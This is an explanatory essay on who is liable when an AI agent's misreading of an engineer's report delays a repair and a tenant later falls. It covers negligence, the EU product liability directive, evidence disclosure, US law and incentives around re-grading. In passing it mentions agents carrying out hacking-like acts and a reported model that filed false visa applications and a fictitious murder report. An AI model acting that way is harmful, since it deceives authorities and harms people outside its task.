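The tenant could sue the developer for negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists the usual requirements: the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. The court judges the precautions by what the developer knew, or should have known, at the time.

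US courts sometimes use a comparison known as the Hand formula, after the judge who proposed it in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that in early 2027 a test on unusual rating scales would have cost €20,000 and had a 0.5% chance of preventing €1.8 million of harm. The expected benefit was €9,000, so the developer could reasonably skip the test. By February 2028 it knew about the 50 misread reports. If early repairs would have cost €500,000 and prevented an expected €1.8 million of harm, doing nothing was careless. The re-grading is therefore weak evidence of negligence in 2027 and strong evidence of negligence in 2028. Jurors who know about the fall may still put the 2027 risk far above 0.5%, as people did with the flood in Kamin and Rachlinski's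 mock trial.

A product liability claim is about the product instead of the developer's conduct. Under EU law, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. US law is closer to negligence. In many states, a person who claims that a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which involves weighing costs and benefits much as a negligence claim does.

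A late verdict can therefore support one claim and not the other:

| What the late verdict shows | Negligence | Defect under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| The railing had a hidden flaw, and the agent read the report correctly | No | No |
| The agent misread the scale, and an ordinary test would have caught it | Probably | Probably |
| The agent misread the scale despite thorough testing | Probably not | Probably |
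| The agent met the standard of 2027, but a newer version would have done better | No | Not for that reason alone |

Whichever claim she makes, the tenant also has to show that the misreading caused her fall. Rerunning the agent's decision with the scale explained would help. If the agent schedules the repair for 2027 in 19 of 20 reruns, the misreading probably caused the fall, unless the housing company habitually ignores its own schedule.

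### Developer, deployer and user

The developer that built the agent, the housing company that deployed it, and the property manager who used it could each have prevented the fall. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, because responsibility for an agent is often split among companies that each know only part of what happened.

The property manager may have been careless not to open the engineer's report, but employers usually have to pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness at work. The housing company also has its own duties as a landlord. It had the report, and it set up an approval process in which managers saw only summaries.

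Warning people to check the agent's work may not protect the developer from liability. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. That case concerned information, not an injury, but the property manager also relied on an AI summary.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Terms like these may decide which company pays in the end, but under EU product liability law, neither they nor the housing company's carelessness can reduce what the developer owes the tenant. If her losses are €900,000, she can claim the whole amount from the developer, which can then try to recover a share from the housing company under national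 law. A court can reduce the payment if the tenant was herself at fault, for example because she climbed on the railing.

A deployer can also take on a developer's liability. EU law treats a company as the manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. Rewording the agent's letters to tenants would not count as a substantial modification. Letting the agent control the lifts might, if the developer hadn't foreseen that use and it created a new danger.

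### What the EU directive covers

These product liability rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers software however the customer gets it, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

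The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which some law firms still give, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules.

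Under the directive, people but not companies can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. The tenant could therefore claim for her injury and the wages she lost because of it. An applicant whom the lender's agent wrongly refused, or an investor who bought a bad loan, would usually have no claim because the harm is purely financial.

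### Control continues after the sale

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Software developers often can't use this defence, because the directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its software, its updates or its failure to provide an update needed for safety.

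The developer would be just as liable if the version sold in January 2027 had read rating scales correctly and a February update had introduced the mistake. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer that trains its agent on late verdicts is therefore responsible for how that training changes the agent.

The corrected version from February 2028 doesn't prove that the old one was defective, because the directive rules out that conclusion when the only evidence is that a better product or update exists. This protects developers who keep improving their agents. But the tenant has much better evidence than that, because the re-grading record describes the fault and lists 50 examples. The correction also didn't help her, since the old plan remained in force.

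### Getting hold of the evidence

The tenant probably doesn't know how the agent made its decision, and the developer has the records. Under the directive, if she brings a claim and presents enough evidence to make it plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

Re-grading records are an obvious target for disclosure orders. Germany's draft law covered product monitoring data, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that the final act goes further and lets courts order disclosure from people and organisations outside the case, which could include suppliers, software providers and the authorities that monitor product safety. A defendant may also have to create a document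 from information it already has, such as a list of the 50 misread reports. But compiling old verdicts is different from making new ones, so this rule doesn't clearly require a developer to re-grade decisions it has never reviewed.

The burden of proof is normally on the tenant, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
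- It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If she has proved a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

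The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the railing broke because of a collision the week before.

### Defects nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. For software, the relevant period includes the time the product was still under the manufacturer's control. The test is objective, so it isn't enough for this developer to say that it didn't know about the defect.

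The defence would fail here because the developer discovered the fault 13 months before the fall. It would probably fail even if the developer had never looked, since anyone could have found the fault by giving the agent a few reports that used different scales. The defence is better suited to a fault that no existing testing method could reveal.

Countries can restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for certain genetically engineered products.

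### How long the tenant has

The directive sets three time limits. Suppose the developer put the agent on the market in January 2027 and the tenant learns in June 2030 that it had misread the report:

| Limit | When it starts | Last date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | When she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable | June 2033 |
| 10 years | When the product goes on the market or into service | January 2037 |
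| 25 years, if an injury was slow to appear | As above | January 2052 |

A claimant must meet the three-year limit and also the 10-year or 25-year limit, whichever applies. The 25-year limit is for injuries that are slow to appear, such as lung disease from a building material that the agent wrongly classed as safe. It probably wouldn't help someone who fell from a balcony in 2038, because the injury would be immediate even though the decision was old. Ordinary updates don't restart the 10-year period, but a substantial modification does.

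These limits are much longer than the six months that the AI Act requires companies to keep logs. A developer that deletes its logs after six months can't disclose them later, so it may avoid the presumption that applies when a company withholds evidence. But it will also struggle to disprove the other presumptions.

### Which countries have changed their laws

EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with drafts. Seven had taken only early steps, and the remaining five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number and date of Lithuania's act. Germany published its act on 27 October.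 Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, although the Irish government had said it would meet the deadline.

An EU directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country adopts it, so a tenant in a country that hasn't yet done so might have to rely on older law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The national laws may also differ slightly. Finland and Sweden plan to leave out the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulty of proof, which could make the presumption easier to use.

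Britain has not adopted the directive, but its Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products. Northern Ireland must follow the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements.

### Warnings and repairs in American courts

If the balcony were in the United States, the developer's silence after February 2028 might be the strongest part of the tenant's case. Many states recognise a duty to warn about dangers discovered after a sale. An influential summary of US product law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, sets out when a reasonable seller would give such a warning:

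- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know about the risk.
- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

The developer meets all of these conditions. It knows which customers use the agent, it can email them, and they can inspect their railings. A hammer manufacturer would have much more trouble finding its customers. The phrase "reasonably should know" also means a developer can't always avoid the duty by refusing to look for problems.

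Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody can use that change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might leave dangers in place to avoid looking guilty. The court can still allow the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the change was possible if the company denies it.

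Rule 407 gives little protection when harm comes late, because it covers only measures taken after the injury. The developer corrected the agent in February 2028, after the bad decision but before the fall in March 2029, so the tenant could use the correction as evidence. Many federal courts also treat an investigation as separate from the repair that follows it, which leaves the re-grading report unprotected. Putting lawyers in charge of the review may keep some of their discussions confidential, but not the underlying facts. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, communications with a company's in-house lawyers aren't protected at all.

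### New American cases and bills

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright, but existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws may apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed. The ruling shows that a court may treat AI software as a product, though it doesn't mean the claims succeeded.

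Two suits against OpenAI in 2026 rely partly on other laws. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside party. Neither suit is likely to settle how courts should treat a decision that injures someone two years later.

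The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in a Bloomberg report that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that "no one could be liable under current law" (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new safety rules.

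Several proposals would change the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill in October that would make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their agents' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would address Hawthorne's question, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, of whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the danger. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed letting people sue for financial harm as well as injuries (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026), which would cover some of the lender's mistakes that the EU directive leaves out.

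The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm or the conduct behind it came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. A developer could then be liable under rules that didn't exist when its agent made the decision. That might help victims, but critics could object that the standard had changed after the decision.

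### Why a developer may prefer not to look

Re-grading can create evidence against the developer and give it knowledge that triggers a duty to act. The developer in the example would have been harder to sue if it had never reviewed its old decisions. According to a commentary on Mondaq, in the hacking incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that caused the harm held the main records and reviewed them only after an outside event. Companies may also be slow to disclose the problems they find, as OpenAI's 30-day delay in notifying Australia shows.

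To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose that in February 2028, before the developer has looked, one misread report has already led to an injury and the others will lead to two more. Each injury causes €900,000 of harm, and each victim has a 30% chance of winning that amount from the developer. The expected cost of not looking is 3 × €900,000 × 30%, or €810,000.

The developer pays €100,000 for a review and €500,000 for early repairs, which together prevent the two future injuries. The review also raises the first victim's chance of winning to 90%, which adds an expected €810,000 and brings the developer's total to €1.41 million. Skipping the review saves the developer €600,000 but leaves two more people injured, at a cost of €1.8 million.

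The incentive isn't always this strong, because re-grading can also show that the agent made a sound decision, which may discourage a weak claim. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, made a similar point at a German parliamentary hearing, reported in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He expected the prospect of court-ordered disclosure to encourage defendants to share evidence early when it shows that a claim is hopeless. But a developer that suspects its records would support the claim doesn't have this incentive.

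### Changing the incentive

A law could protect the review, punish the failure to do one, or make it easier to sue a developer that hasn't done one. With the same figures, the developer's expected costs would be:

| Rule | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | €810,000 | €1,410,000 |
| Victims can't use the review in court | €810,000 | €870,000 |
| €1 million fine for not looking, with a 70% chance of detection | €1,510,000 | €1,410,000 |
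| Courts presume a defect if there was no review, so victims win 60% of the time | €1,620,000 | €1,410,000 |

Medicine and aviation give some legal protection to those who report mistakes. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations. Patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, but they can still get their own medical records. In aviation, pilots and other staff can report mistakes to a NASA programme that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

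One objection to protection is that it hides evidence from victims. In the table, it cuts the cost of looking by €540,000, all of which comes from the first victim's expected compensation. She could still ask for the agent's transcript, as a patient can ask for a medical record, but she would have to pay an expert to find the mistake again. She might not know that an agent had planned the repair.

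A fairer rule would protect the reviewers' opinions only if the developer kept the original records, notified the people affected and corrected the danger. But notifying victims would help them sue. If it raised the first victim's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the review would cost the developer €1.14 million, and the developer would again prefer not to do it. So if the protection is fair to victims, developers may also need some pressure to carry out the review.

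Developers also have different incentives from pilots. A pilot who sends a report risks a personal penalty and gains little by hiding a fault in the aircraft, but a developer has a product to sell and could put embarrassing material into a protected review to keep it from customers and courts. The law should therefore protect only new analysis and leave transcripts and logs open to disclosure.

Governments could instead require reviews. The AI Act's monitoring rules will require them for high-risk systems, but an agent that schedules repairs may not count as high-risk. A yearly review of a random sample would be a modest requirement, and even a small sample would have exposed Michigan's false fraud findings. Companies can do compulsory reviews badly, so an outside body could choose the sample and plant known errors in it.

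Fines work only if regulators can detect a missing review, which is difficult unless developers have to file a report. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, told developers in October that it would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Its statement named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A duty to report known incidents would help victims, but it could give developers a reason not to look for incidents unless they were also required to look.

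A presumption against developers that don't review old decisions is probably the best of these options, because it encourages review without taking evidence away from victims. It goes further than the EU directive, which penalises a defendant for withholding evidence but not for failing to investigate. Courts would have to decide how much review is enough, and a small developer might need to do less than a large one. Insurers could help set that standard by making regular re-grading a condition of cover. Keith reports that a panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the US system for nuclear accidents.

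### Taking back executives' pay

Executives may also have a personal reason to avoid late verdicts if their bonuses depend on first grades. US company law offers a possible remedy. Under Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 10D-1, stock exchanges must require listed companies that correct a material error in their accounts to recover certain bonuses. The company recalculates each executive's bonuses for the previous three financial years using the corrected figures and takes back any excess. It must do this even if the executive did nothing wrong, and it can't insure the executive against the loss.

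A developer could use the same calculation for its agents. Suppose an executive receives a €500,000 bonus because reviewers found mistakes in 2% of its agents' repair plans, and would have received €200,000 at a rate of 5%. If re-grading later shows that the true rate was 5%, the executive returns €300,000. The developer should take money back only when the mistake rate was measured wrongly, because doing so whenever a railing breaks would punish executives for bad luck.

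Rule 10D-1 wouldn't apply to this bonus, because it covers pay based on financial results or share prices. There doesn't seem to be any prominent proposal to extend it to late verdicts on AI agents. The model would also be harder to apply to agents, because accounts have established standards and outside auditors, while re-grading has no agreed standards. An executive who could lose €300,000 might try to weaken or delay the review.

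It would be simpler to hold back part of the bonus until the follow-up window closes. EU banking rules already require many banks to delay at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses for several years. The developer could pay the delayed part only after outside reviewers had re-graded a random sample of the agent's plans, so an executive who blocked the review would have to wait for the money.
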